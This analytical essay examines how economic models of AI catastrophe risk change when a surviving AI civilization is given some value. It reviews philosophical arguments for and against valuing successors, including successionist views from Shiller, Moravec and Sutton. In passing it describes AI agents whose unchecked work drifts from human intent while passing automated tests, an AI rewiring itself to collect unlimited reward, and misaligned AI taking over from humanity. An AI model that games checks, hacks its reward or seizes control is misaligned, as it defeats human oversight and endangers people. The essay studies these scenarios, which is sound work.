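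In Jones's 2025 model of spending on safety, people consume as usual in the year of the catastrophe and lose everything afterward. Lashkari shows that if a life is worth $10 million and the risk is 1%, each person should spend about $100,000 times the elasticity of risk to spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.1, that is about $10,000. (Jones's baseline comes to 16% of $86,000, or almost $14,000.) If the successor world is worth a fraction s of the future at stake, the loss is multiplied by 1 − s, and so is the spending. The $10,000 becomes $5,000 at s = 0.5, $20,000 at s = −1, and zero at s = 1.

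The closest published relative of s is a parameter in a model that has no extinction event. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study an economy in which AI agents can do more and more work while people can check only part of it. Some of the unchecked work drifts away from what anyone wanted. It passes automated tests and looks like output, but uses up real resources. Catalini and colleagues call the volume of this activity X_A and treat it as a predator on the economy's surplus, which would otherwise go to human consumption, C_Y, or to investment. They write total welfare as

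W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λV(X_A)] dt,

where r is the discount rate, V is the utility of the agents' consumption and λ, the "Identity Parameter", lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agents are parasites and everything they take is waste. At λ = 1 they are humanity's descendants and what they take is an inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to nothing without loss, as long as V(X_A) were high enough to compensate.

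λ is only one ingredient of s. It sets how much AI welfare counts, and V(X_A) sets how much of it there is, so two people who both hold λ = 1 can disagree completely about s. Since λ cannot be negative, the model can show a worthless successor through λ but a terrible one only if V itself is below zero. X_A is also an odd stand-in for the welfare of AI systems. It covers only unverified activity that has drifted from human intent, so a contented AI workforce that did exactly what people asked would add nothing to the λ term.

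Catalini and colleagues describe the policy problem as a binary choice between λ = 0 and λ = 1, but their formula also allows values in between. Suppose U and V are both logarithms and a planner divides a fixed surplus between humans and agents. The agents get a third of it at λ = 0.5 and half at λ = 1, because each additional unit of consumption matters less than the one before. Under these assumptions, a planner who counted AI systems fully would share with them but never let human consumption fall to zero. Catalini and colleagues do not assign numbers to λ or calculate an acceptable risk. They suggest that enhancing human abilities could make the question moot by keeping people the intellectual equals of their machines, but they concede that a shared understanding of physics does not guarantee shared goals.

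Growiec and Prettner's model of delayed extinction takes a successor easily. Their planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over. If a successor then carries on with a fraction s of the yearly welfare that humans would have had, the loss shrinks by the factor 1 − s. At their 3% discount rate, the minimum becomes roughly

196 + log(1 − s)/0.03 years.

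The figure is 219 years at s = −1, 173 at s = 0.5 and 119 at s = 0.9. Halving the loss reduces the figure by only 23 years, because at a 3% discount rate a loss also halves if it comes 23 years later.

### What makes s large or small

A rough formula breaks s into parts that people can argue about separately:

s = λ × n × w × L / U₀.

λ is the weight a planner gives to AI welfare, n is the number of AI minds for each human alive today, w is the yearly welfare of each mind in Jones's units, and L is the discounted number of years the successor world lasts. In Jones's richer model with γ = 2, U₀ is 325. A successor world might last forever and have one AI mind per human, each given full weight and as well off as an average American today. At the same 2% discount rate, its value is 1 × 6 × 50 = 300 units, which makes s 0.92 and raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 40%. With one mind for every two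 humans, s is 0.46 and the cutoff is 8.7%. With 1.09 minds per human, s exceeds 1 and there is no cutoff.

The number of minds could rise by far more than 9%. Growiec and Prettner note that software can be copied perfectly at no cost and can run on all available hardware, and they expect an automated economy to grow as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. If each mind needed a fixed amount of computing power, an AI population that started at a hundredth of humanity's size and grew by 20% a year would overtake humanity in about 25 years. But they also think one AI may come to dominate the rest. If that system ran in billions of copies, n would differ by a factor of billions depending on whether the copies counted as one mind or as billions, and economics cannot settle which count is right.

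The acceptable risk also depends heavily on how value grows with population. Jones's planner adds up everyone's welfare, so doubling the population at the same level of welfare doubles the value. The general welfare formula in Growiec and Prettner raises population to a power ν between 0 and 1. With 100 AI minds per human, each as well off as people today, s is 92 if ν = 1, 9.2 if ν = 0.5 and 0.92 if ν = 0, where only average welfare counts. There is no cutoff on acceptable risk in the first two cases, and the cutoff is 40% in the last.

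If AI systems have the same utility function as humans, welfare per mind has a ceiling. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, so no amount of wealth could make one AI mind worth much more than one comfortable human. But AI systems might not share that ceiling. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay critical of utilitarianism, describes a "utility monster", a being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that it would do more good with any resource than humans could. If each AI mind enjoyed ten times the yearly welfare of an average American, one AI mind for every ten people would match humanity's present total. Welfare per mind could also be negative, which would make s negative, since a mind capable of intense pleasure might also be capable of intense suffering. If the AI systems have no experiences at all, s is 0 however many of them there are and however much they produce.

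The cutoff depends on how long the AI civilization lasts. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI stops working, perhaps after altering itself to collect unlimited reward. If humans were already extinct, that would leave an empty world. If the successor with one mind per human lasted ten years, s would be 0.17 and the cutoff 5.8%. If it lasted a century, s would be 0.80 and the cutoff 20%.

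Population growth and the risk of collapse both change the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* discounts human welfare at the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. For AI minds, copying takes the place of birth and deletion the place of death. If the chance of collapse raises the successor's rate from 2% to 5%, L drops from 50 years to 20, s is 0.37 and the cutoff is 7.5%, so the successor has almost no effect on the cutoff. If net copying instead lowers the rate to 1%, L is 100 years, s is 1.85 and there is no cutoff.

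The discount rate also determines whether the distant future can dominate the calculation. A successor world might contain nothing of value for a thousand years and then a billion AI minds for every human now alive, each as happy as an average American. At a 2% discount rate, its s is about 1.9, hardly more than that of a successor that starts tomorrow with two such minds per human. At 1%, its s is about 41,000. Both figures assume that humanity would never expand in the same way without AI. If it would, the vast numbers also appear in U₀ and largely cancel.

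If a planner barely discounts the future and AI does not lengthen lives, δ₀ is close to zero. The extended cutoff is then also close to zero for any fixed s below 1, but it jumps to 100% at s = 1. The planner's decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether successors would be as good as humans, and hardly at all on growth, γ or the value of a statistical life.

### AI minds that exist when humans survive

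If AI minds count after a catastrophe, they should also count when the AI succeeds and humans live alongside it. The basic formula leaves them out of U₁. Suppose the same AI population, worth sU₀, comes into being either way. The planner then compares U₀ with (1 − δ)U₁ + sU₀, and the cutoff is

δ₀ + s(1 − δ₀).

For δ₀ = 4.9% and s = 0.5, the cutoff is 52%, compared with 9.3% before. The AI minds are now a benefit of building the AI whether or not humans survive, so they outweigh a good deal of human risk. Bad successors also matter more. If s is below about −0.05, the cutoff is negative and the planner refuses even a perfectly safe AI, because the misery of its machines would outweigh everything that humans gained. As before, the limit on acceptable risk disappears at s = 1.

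Which version applies depends on whether a successful AI would create as many minds as a misaligned one. People might build only a few AI systems, or build them so that they feel nothing, in which case the basic formula is right. Or a flourishing shared civilization might contain more happy AI minds than a misaligned AI would create. The cutoff would then be higher than in the basic formula for any s below 1, and the planner would have an additional reason to want humans to stay in charge.

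### Catastrophes that leave no successor

Some AI catastrophes, such as Jones's lethal virus, would probably leave no AI civilization behind. If a share q of catastrophes leaves a successor and the rest leave an empty world, the average value after a catastrophe is qsU₀, so qs replaces s in the formula.

Allowing for catastrophes that leave no successor moves the cutoff back toward its published value, most strongly where s is high. With δ₀ = 4.9% and s = 0.9, the cutoff is 34% if every catastrophe leaves a successor and 8.6% if half do. The cutoff disappears only when s reaches 1/q. For example, if one catastrophe in five leaves a successor, that successor must be worth five times the human future before the planner will accept a risk however large it is.

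A terrible successor world can substantially lower the acceptable risk even if few catastrophes lead to it. If one catastrophe in ten leads to a world with s = −10 and the others leave nothing, the expected value after a catastrophe, qs, is −1. The cutoff for acceptable risk is then 2.5%, about half the published figure.

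## Arguments for counting a successor world as nothing

If AI systems feel nothing, a world that contains only them may be no better than an empty one, and valuing it at zero is easy to accept. If they could have good lives, that value needs a better defense, and there are three arguments for it: that only people who already exist count, that a planner acts on behalf of humans, and that it is acceptable for people to favor their own kind.

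### Only existing people count

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who already exist. Someone who never exists misses nothing, so choosing not to create a billion happy AI minds deprives no one, and creating them cannot make up for anyone's death. Many people already think this way about children. They don't believe that a couple who choose not to have a child have harmed that child, even if the child would have been happy. On an *impersonal view*, by contrast, the value of a future depends on the welfare in it, no matter who has that welfare.

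Jones counts only existing people in the baseline of his 2025 draft paper, which assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should spend to make it less likely to kill them. His benchmark is Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In the model, each person picks an amount x to spend on safety that maximizes

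u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where c is what the person consumes during the dangerous period, δ(x) is the risk that remains, β is a discount factor and V is the welfare of the rest of that person's life. The formula has no term for what happens after extinction. V would be the same whether the AI died out the next day or founded a civilization full of happy minds.

Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption. The danger comes after ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left to lose, and with discounting this reduces the figure to about 120 years. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to each person losing 1.2 years' consumption. Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the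 risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

In another version, people care somewhat about future generations, whose welfare Jones values at twice what people now alive stand to lose. Spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% with the baseline inputs, and the average across simulations rises to 18.4%. This version goes beyond a person-affecting view but still counts only humans. If a successor world were worth as much as the future generations it displaced, the extra loss would disappear and spending would fall back to 15.8%, but no further, because people alive today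 would still lose their lives.

Someone who counts only existing people can also accept enormous risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it lengthens the average life if

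(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

which makes the cutoff 97%. This is Jones's formula for the cutoff, 1 − U₀/U₁, with existing people's years of life in place of total welfare.

Bostrom excludes AI successors by considering only existing people and by setting aside "digital minds with moral status" as one of several "arcane" subjects. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. His δ is the probability that everyone dies. Since a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all humans, he thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable δ, perhaps as high as 100%.

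### How one view gives both strict and lax limits

Jones's and Bostrom's results are compatible. Bostrom compares AI with a future in which everyone now alive dies of something else, while Jones takes the AI as given. Someone who would accept a 97% risk rather than die of old age should still pay a great deal to reduce that risk, and should pay more if surviving means a longer life. When Jones raises the value of a life after AI from $10 million to $15 million, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 20.2%.

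The cutoff also depends on how the AI would benefit the people who take the risk. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to different benefits. Its last two rows use Jones's units of flow utility, in which an average American today has 6 a year.

| What existing people gain if the AI succeeds | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
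| 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |
| No extra years, but 7 units a year (the ceiling for γ = 2) | 14% |
| No extra years, but 6.5 units a year (the ceiling for γ = 3) | 8% |

A successor world has a value of zero in all six rows, so the range from 8% to 97% comes entirely from assumptions about medicine, wealth and patience.

People who can wait should accept much less risk than people who must choose between now and never. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while safety work cuts the remaining AI risk by a fixed percentage each year. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

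(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If it declines by 10% a year, they should launch at a risk of 19%. If it halves every year, they should launch at 3.4%. So a person who would take a 97% risk over never having the AI should still refuse a 50% risk today, and wait about nine years, if each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains.

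In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once developers have a finished system to study. The best policy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work underground or into military programs.

### What the person-affecting argument leaves out

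The person-affecting argument excludes AI successors because they do not exist yet, so a planner who accepts it should also exclude future humans. Jones's earlier models count humans who are not yet born and omit only the AI systems, so the argument cannot justify the value of zero that those models give a successor world. A person-affecting view would also have to count any AI system that already existed, had a welfare of its own and would live on in the successor world.

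Extinction is a problem for a strict version of the view even when AI plays no part. Suppose a drug would make everyone alive slightly happier but also infertile. Nobody who exists would be worse off, so the strict view implies that people should take it, even though humanity would then die out. It also gives no weight to AI minds that do not yet exist, even if they would spend their whole existence in pain.

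Defenders can answer both cases. Many accept an asymmetry: the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create them. The suffering AI minds then count, but the value of a successor world can never be more than zero, so it can be worse than an empty world but not better. Defenders can also point out that most people want children, or want humanity to continue, so the drug would deprive them of something they care about.

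This second reply depends on people's wishes about what happens after they die, which Bostrom's calculations leave out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes this omission in *Full speed ahead!*. He cares about future generations and finds no room for that concern in Bostrom's paper. He suspects that most people would think it insane to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He is also dismayed that the paper comes from Bostrom, whose essay *Astronomical Waste* helped to found longtermism. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies that essay as the origin of the belief that threats to humanity's existence carry a moral weight that ordinary risks lack.

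Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". That seems a little unfair, since the paper's subtitle mentions "existing people" and a footnote grants that people may have preferences about future generations. But Haggstrom's criticism of the calculation is sound, and including those preferences changes the result. At a 3% discount rate, the cutoff for a 1,400-year life drops from 44% to 28% if everyone values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, and to 7% if they value it ten times as much.

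People's wishes about successors must then also count. The 28% would rise to 35% if people thought an AI civilization would be half as good a continuation as a human one, and it would fall if they hated the idea. Valuing a successor world at zero therefore follows only from a narrow person-affecting view, which counts what people experience during their lives but not what they want for the world afterward.

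In another footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This creates a difficulty even for readers who care only about people now alive. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would then count as worthwhile under his simplest formula, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. A person-affecting view does not have to add up life-years in this way, since it defines whose lives matter but not how to trade one person's life against another's.

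### A planner acts for humans

A planner might leave out AI successors because the planner's job is to act for a particular group of people. A lawyer who negotiates for a client does not add the other side's gains to the client's, and the trustees of a pension fund may not give the money to strangers who need it more. On this argument, a government holds its power on behalf of its people and has no right to trade their lives for benefits to anyone else, including AI successors. This is probably the most natural reading of Growiec and Prettner's "human-centric" welfare function, and unlike the person-affecting argument, it can include humans who are not yet born.

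Governments do, however, give some weight to people outside their own population. They send aid abroad and accept limits on how they may treat foreigners, even in war. Their economic calculations are less consistent. When estimating the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, US agencies have counted damage worldwide under some administrations and only damage to the United States under others. The estimates differ widely even though the climate science is much the same, so the choice of whom to count matters as much there as in the AI models.

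A defender of the zero value can reply that governments must not harm outsiders but do not have to benefit them. A state may not poison a neighboring country's river to help its own farmers, but it can set its income tax without asking whether foreigners would gain. The duty not to harm protects only those who exist, so a government that declines to create an AI mind breaks no duty toward it. This is a good reply as long as the AI systems are hypothetical. Once a country contained millions of AI systems that could suffer, the duty would apply to them too, and a planner could no longer ignore what happened to them in a catastrophe or a success.

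Economists could instead value a successor world the way they often value wildlife. Animals cannot vote or be citizens, yet many countries punish cruelty to them while also permitting factory farming. Cost-benefit analyses often value wildlife by how much people would pay to protect it, so the animals count to the extent that humans care about them. The value of a successor world under this method could be positive, negative or zero, and it would come from asking people instead of from the structure of the model. A planner who represents humans has little reason to object, because the figure would express what those humans want.

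Future people are the hardest case for the argument because they have never voted, paid taxes or given anyone a mandate, yet Jones's model counts them. A defender might say that a government represents a continuing community that includes its future members, but would then need a test of membership. If the test is being human, the argument depends on partiality toward one's own species, which needs its own defense. If the test is taking part in a common society, AI systems that had worked and traded with people under the same laws might pass. An AI civilization that grew out of such a society would have a much better claim to membership than one that began by killing everybody in it.

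A representative also needs the consent of the people represented, at least for unusual risks. A surgeon, for example, may not perform a dangerous operation without consent just because it would raise the patient's life expectancy. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom discusses surgery but never mentions consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. No national government could provide that majority alone, because any one country's voters are a minority of those who would die. A planner can therefore use representation to justify leaving AI successors out of the sum, but must also explain who agreed to the risk.

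### Partiality to one's own kind

Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with suitable AI systems would be good, or at least no loss. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes it out of "a preference toward my own kind", though she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. Parents do more for their own children than for other people's, and hardly anyone thinks they need to prove that their children are better. Panickssery extends this partiality to humanity. She would not kill or sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she does not want this for her species either.

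Panickssery does not claim that humans matter more from an impartial point of view. In reply to a comment, she says it would be odd to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own. But she expects most people to share her wish that humanity continue, and that shared wish is enough for them to act on together. An AI system could likewise prefer other AI systems without either side being mistaken.

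The obvious objection is that this is *speciesism*, a term that the philosopher Peter Singer popularized for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Singer compares it to racism. A racist also prefers his own kind and may feel that the preference is natural. Panickssery describes her preference as hardwired by biology, and one reader answered that an urge to hurt opponents is hardwired too, and that decent people work to suppress it. Another reader thought this a poor comparison because people can keep some inherited preferences without giving up anything else they care about, while vengefulness interferes with their other goals. This reply only partly succeeds, because a preference for humans could also conflict with other things people value, such as happiness wherever it occurs.

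Bernard Williams gave a more thorough answer in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. Williams agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. He thinks humans are important to humans, and that it is a mistake to look for any further importance behind that.

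Williams also rejects the comparison with racism. Racists seldom offer skin color by itself as a reason, but add false claims about intelligence or character as rationalizations. People who rescue a stranger because "it's a human being" are not hiding any such further claim, and would find it strange to be asked for one. Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without humans. He suggests that the remaining question is then which side we are on. Much the same question would arise if the superior beings were AI systems that humans had built.

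Singer has objected that people also ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, to shame anyone who doubts the cause. He is right that the question cannot settle which loyalties are legitimate. But the charge of speciesism is weaker against Panickssery than against someone who mistreats an animal. Cruelty to animals, like racism, harms individuals who exist, while people who decline to build their own replacements harm nobody, at least while they are only a plan.

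### Whether partiality supports zero or a discount

Loyalty to humans can justify fighting off the aliens without implying that their civilization is worthless. A mother who would save her own child before two strangers' children still thinks the strangers' children matter, and she should save them if she could do so without harming her own. Williams does not think that concern for humans rules out concern for other animals.

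Panickssery agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. That makes sense only if a successor world is better than an empty one, so her position also implies that s is above zero for at least some successors. But she rejects the idea that we should choose to replace humanity because the successor would be better. Her family example concerns the same choice. Someone who would never exchange their relatives for nicer people could still hope that the neighbors survived a fire that killed the whole family.

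She also interprets "my own kind" broadly. She accepts very gradual change, if each generation endorses the next and gives rise to it. She thinks she might even accept the descendants of accurate simulations of her family, as long as every simulated person along the way had a full life. She contrasts this with chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. On this view, a successor's value depends on its ancestry and how it came to power as well as on how well its members live, so using a single s for all AI successors would leave out differences that affect their value.

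If partiality supports a discount, how the discount works matters more than its size. Suppose a planner with γ = 2 gives each AI mind 1% of the weight of a human. With one AI mind per human, each as well off as an average American, s is about 0.01 and the cutoff stays at 4.9%. With 100 such minds per human, s is about 0.92, and the formula δ₀/(1 − s(1 − δ₀)) gives a cutoff of about 40%. This is the same cutoff as if the planner had counted one mind per human in full. Since software is easy to copy, a planner who discounts each mind may end up with nearly the same policy as an impartial one.

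A planner could instead limit the weight of the whole successor world. If that world can never count for more than a tenth as much as the human future, the cutoff with γ = 2 is at most 5.4%, however many AI minds there are. Family loyalty seems to work more like this, since no number of likeable strangers would be a reason to give away a child. With this kind of partiality, valuing the successor world at zero is a good approximation in the one-time gamble, but not exactly correct.

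### No value, and no value for this planner to count

A planner can enter zero for a successor world because its welfare is outside the planner's remit, while still hoping that any AI civilization that replaced humanity would be a happy one. Pension trustees similarly refuse to donate the fund to famine relief because that is not what the fund is for, not because they think the lives of starving people are worthless.

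A government may be entitled to value a successor world at zero because it acts for its citizens. But a philanthropist who wants to do as much good as possible, for anyone at all, does not represent a particular group and so must decide what a successor world would be worth.

The two kinds of zero also lead to different choices when improving a successor world would cost little. Suppose a developer could spend a dollar to make an AI that escaped human control more likely to lead a good existence, with no added danger to humans. If a successor world has no value, spending even a dollar would be a waste. If it has value that falls outside the planner's job, the planner may not sacrifice human interests for it, but has no reason to stop someone else from spending the dollar.

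Proof that AI systems could be happy would refute the view that a successor world must be worthless. A planner who acts only for humans would still value that world at zero, unless those humans decided that happy machines should count.

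## Views that welcome the replacement of humanity by AI

Successionists think that replacing humanity with suitable AI systems would be no loss, or even a gain. They therefore set the successor value s at 1 or more, where the risk cutoff disappears. Someone can welcome one kind of successor and dread another, so the value they assign depends on which AI systems would replace humanity.

### Inevitable, permissible or good

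Arguments for succession often conflate three claims: that AI will inevitably replace humanity, which is a forecast; that replacement is permissible, meaning humanity would do nothing wrong by giving way; and that it is good, meaning the world would be better for it. Someone can accept the forecast without thinking replacement is permissible, or think it is permissible without thinking it is good.

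Only the claims that replacement is permissible or good bear on s. A person who thinks replacement is permissible because nothing of value would be lost sets s at about 1, and a person who thinks the world would gain sets it higher. Someone might instead think replacement is permissible because humanity has a right to end its own line, much as couples may stay childless whatever that does to the value of the future. That view is compatible with any value of s.

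The forecast can still affect the decision by changing U₀, the value of the future without the AI. If humanity were certain to die out next year unless it used the AI, U₀ would be tiny and almost any gamble would be worth taking, even with s at zero. But people who call replacement inevitable usually mean that it will happen eventually. In Jones's richer model, with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, the first 50 years account for 61% of the value of an endless human future, and the first 200 years for 98%. Under those assumptions, someone who is sure that AI will replace humanity in 200 years has almost as much reason to avoid replacement today as someone who expects humanity to last forever.

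### Shiller's argument for engineered extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that replacement would be good, and he sets out his assumptions unusually clearly. The argument of Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, runs as follows:

1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who comes to exist.
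2. People will be able to design artificial creatures with much better lives than humans have.
3. Humans and these creatures would need the same land, energy and raw materials, and the creatures would get more well-being out of them.
4. Once this is possible, humanity should therefore engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to its creations.

Shiller proposes that people make artificial creatures instead of having children, or that each human generation be much smaller than the last. He rules out force against people now alive and asks nobody to commit suicide. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty. People may have a right to reproductive autonomy that allows them to go on having children, so he claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

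#### Helping generations that do not exist yet

Shiller supports his first premise with the reverse claim, which most people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little now if future generations lose a lot. His example is global warming. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from a warmer climate may exist only because of the policy that caused it. The policy still seems wrong, although no particular person is worse off because of it, a puzzle philosophers call the nonidentity problem. Shiller infers that the wrong lies in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. He sees no good reason to condemn choosing the worse future without also recommending choosing the better one.

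Some defenders of person-affecting views would reject this step because they accept the asymmetry, the view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Shiller answers that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so a morality in which benefits never balanced harms would forbid almost everything.

That answer works against a crude asymmetry but not against a more careful one. Parents may think a child's likely happiness justifies the risk that the child will fall ill, without thinking they had a duty to have the child. Good lives would then offset bad ones without giving anyone a reason to create good lives. On this view, replacing humanity with happy successors would be permissible but no better than declining to do so.

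Shiller also appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favor the artificial child. But it would then also imply that most couples should use eggs and sperm from healthier, happier strangers. Few people would accept that, and those who reject it can reject the extension to AI for the same reason.

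#### Designing better lives

The second premise requires that artificial minds can be conscious, which Shiller assumes without trying to prove, and that their designers can leave out human vices. He argues that human lives set a low standard because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so people age, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly.

Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He answers that designers could then give their creatures the best amount of imperfection, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had it. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build a good life from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution did not make easy to fix. He adds that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space.

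Shiller's argument assumes that people control what their AI successors are like, and this assumption matters more than either reply. He suggests that there is "something selfish" about the fear of AI systems that people cannot predict or control. He might be right if the makers of those systems had chosen every trait and chosen well. But the catastrophes in the economic models come from AI whose makers have lost control, and such an AI might give nobody a good life. His argument therefore supports a high s only for successors that turn out as their designers intended.

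#### Competing for resources

Humans must take up resources that the creatures could use better, or there would be no need for humans to disappear. The benefit of extinction depends on how much humans would otherwise use. Suppose they use a share h of all resources, and artificial creatures get k times as much well-being from the same amount. Replacing the humans raises total well-being by the fraction

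h(k − 1)/(h + (1 − h)k).

With k = 10, replacing humanity makes total well-being ten times as large if humans would otherwise use all resources. The gain is 82% if they would use half and 0.9% if they would use 1%. In the last case, even an enormous k could not raise the gain much above 1%. The argument for replacement is therefore strongest on a crowded Earth and weakest in a large AI economy where humans use a small share of resources. A strict utilitarian would still want AI to have that share, because it could produce ten times as much well-being. But Shiller's principle calls for *greatly* improving the future, and a gain of 1% hardly qualifies.

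Shiller comes close to conceding this when he discusses diversity. He says that if a world without humans would be less varied, a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Humanity would then be a small minority rather than extinct, and that outcome would not support taking a gamble that might kill everyone.

#### The cost to people now alive

Shiller thinks humans could die out in relative comfort, since the last of them would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. A slow decline would be gentle. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8 billion would take about 33 generations, or 1,000 years, to shrink to a single person, and roughly 8 billion more people would be born during that time.

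The greater loss to existing people is that their wishes for descendants and for humanity's survival would go unfulfilled. If they cared about humanity's survival as much as about the rest of their lives, even a painless extinction would be as bad for them as dying. Shiller compares attachment to one's species with biases in favor of one's sex or race, but the principle concerns harm to existing people, and a biased wish can still matter a great deal to the person who has it. The loss would be small only if most people came to think of AI systems as their descendants.

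#### Whether better lives make up for a lost species

Nobody dies early under Shiller's plan, so the new creatures have to make up only for the end of the human line of descent, with its languages, traditions and unfinished projects. If a species matters only because of the lives its members lead, creatures with better lives fully make up for that loss. Shiller doubts that humans have any valuable feature that designers could not reproduce, except perhaps naturalness, and he thinks it arbitrary to treat naturalness as a great virtue.

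History is a better reason than naturalness to value humanity in particular. A museum would not burn a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting, or even a perfect copy, because neither would be the painting Rembrandt made. Someone who values humanity for its history likewise has a reason to keep it, however good its replacement would be. This is a good reason to preserve some humans, but it does not show that a world of happy successors would be worth little. It lowers s by the value lost with humanity's particular history.

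A violent takeover would lower s further because it would cut short the lives of people now alive. In one version of his 2025 model, Jones values future generations at twice what existing people stand to lose, so existing lives make up a third of the total. If AI successors were exactly as valuable as the human generations they displaced, s would be 1 for a peaceful replacement and 2/3 for a takeover that killed everybody. With γ = 2, the cutoff would be about 13% for the violent takeover, while the peaceful replacement would have no limit.

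### Moravec and Sutton on humanity's children

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed artificial descendants three decades before Shiller. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he calls this future "not oblivion". In his view, humans carry two inheritances, genes and culture. Culture is already stored partly in books and computers, and he thinks it will no longer need human bodies once machines can maintain and improve themselves. He also expects machines to become conscious in a way comparable to humans.

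In *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec predicted that robots would outperform people at everything before 2050 and that humans would live much like comfortable retirees. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that taxes on companies could fund this, with the retirement age lowered in steps until it reached birth. But he did not make human consent a condition of being replaced. In quotations from a 1995 *Wired* interview collected by Elon University, he says that progress "is inflicted on people" just as evolution is, and he expects machine intelligence eventually to eliminate humans, though gently.

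Moravec also argued that the details of succession hardly matter. In an article posted to a mailing list as *Re: Moravec article available*, he reasons that any lineage changes so much in the long run that its starting point stops mattering. Whether machines carry on alone or alongside uploaded humans, the universe will shape them into much the same thing if they survive. Even if he is right, this does little to raise s in Jones's model, because the futures would become alike only in the very long run, and everything after the first 200 years adds only 2% to the total. A planner who barely discounted the future would give the convergence much more weight, but would still need a reason to think the end result was good.

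Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist and Turing Award winner, makes a more explicit case that succession is inevitable. He argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that no government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He says the successors could be AI systems or AI-enhanced humans.

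Others can reject the conclusion by arguing that people can coordinate. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton), Sutton also argues that people *should* avoid centralized control based on fear. On his account, succession would then be inevitable partly because of a policy he favors. The last step of his argument also leaves out welfare, since intelligence may bring power to an AI that is miserable or feels nothing.

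Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from the forecast. He told Patel that designed intelligence is the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and that people can choose to see AI systems as offspring and be proud of them. When David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on what Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics", Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), Price also asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, and Sutton began his answer by saying he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

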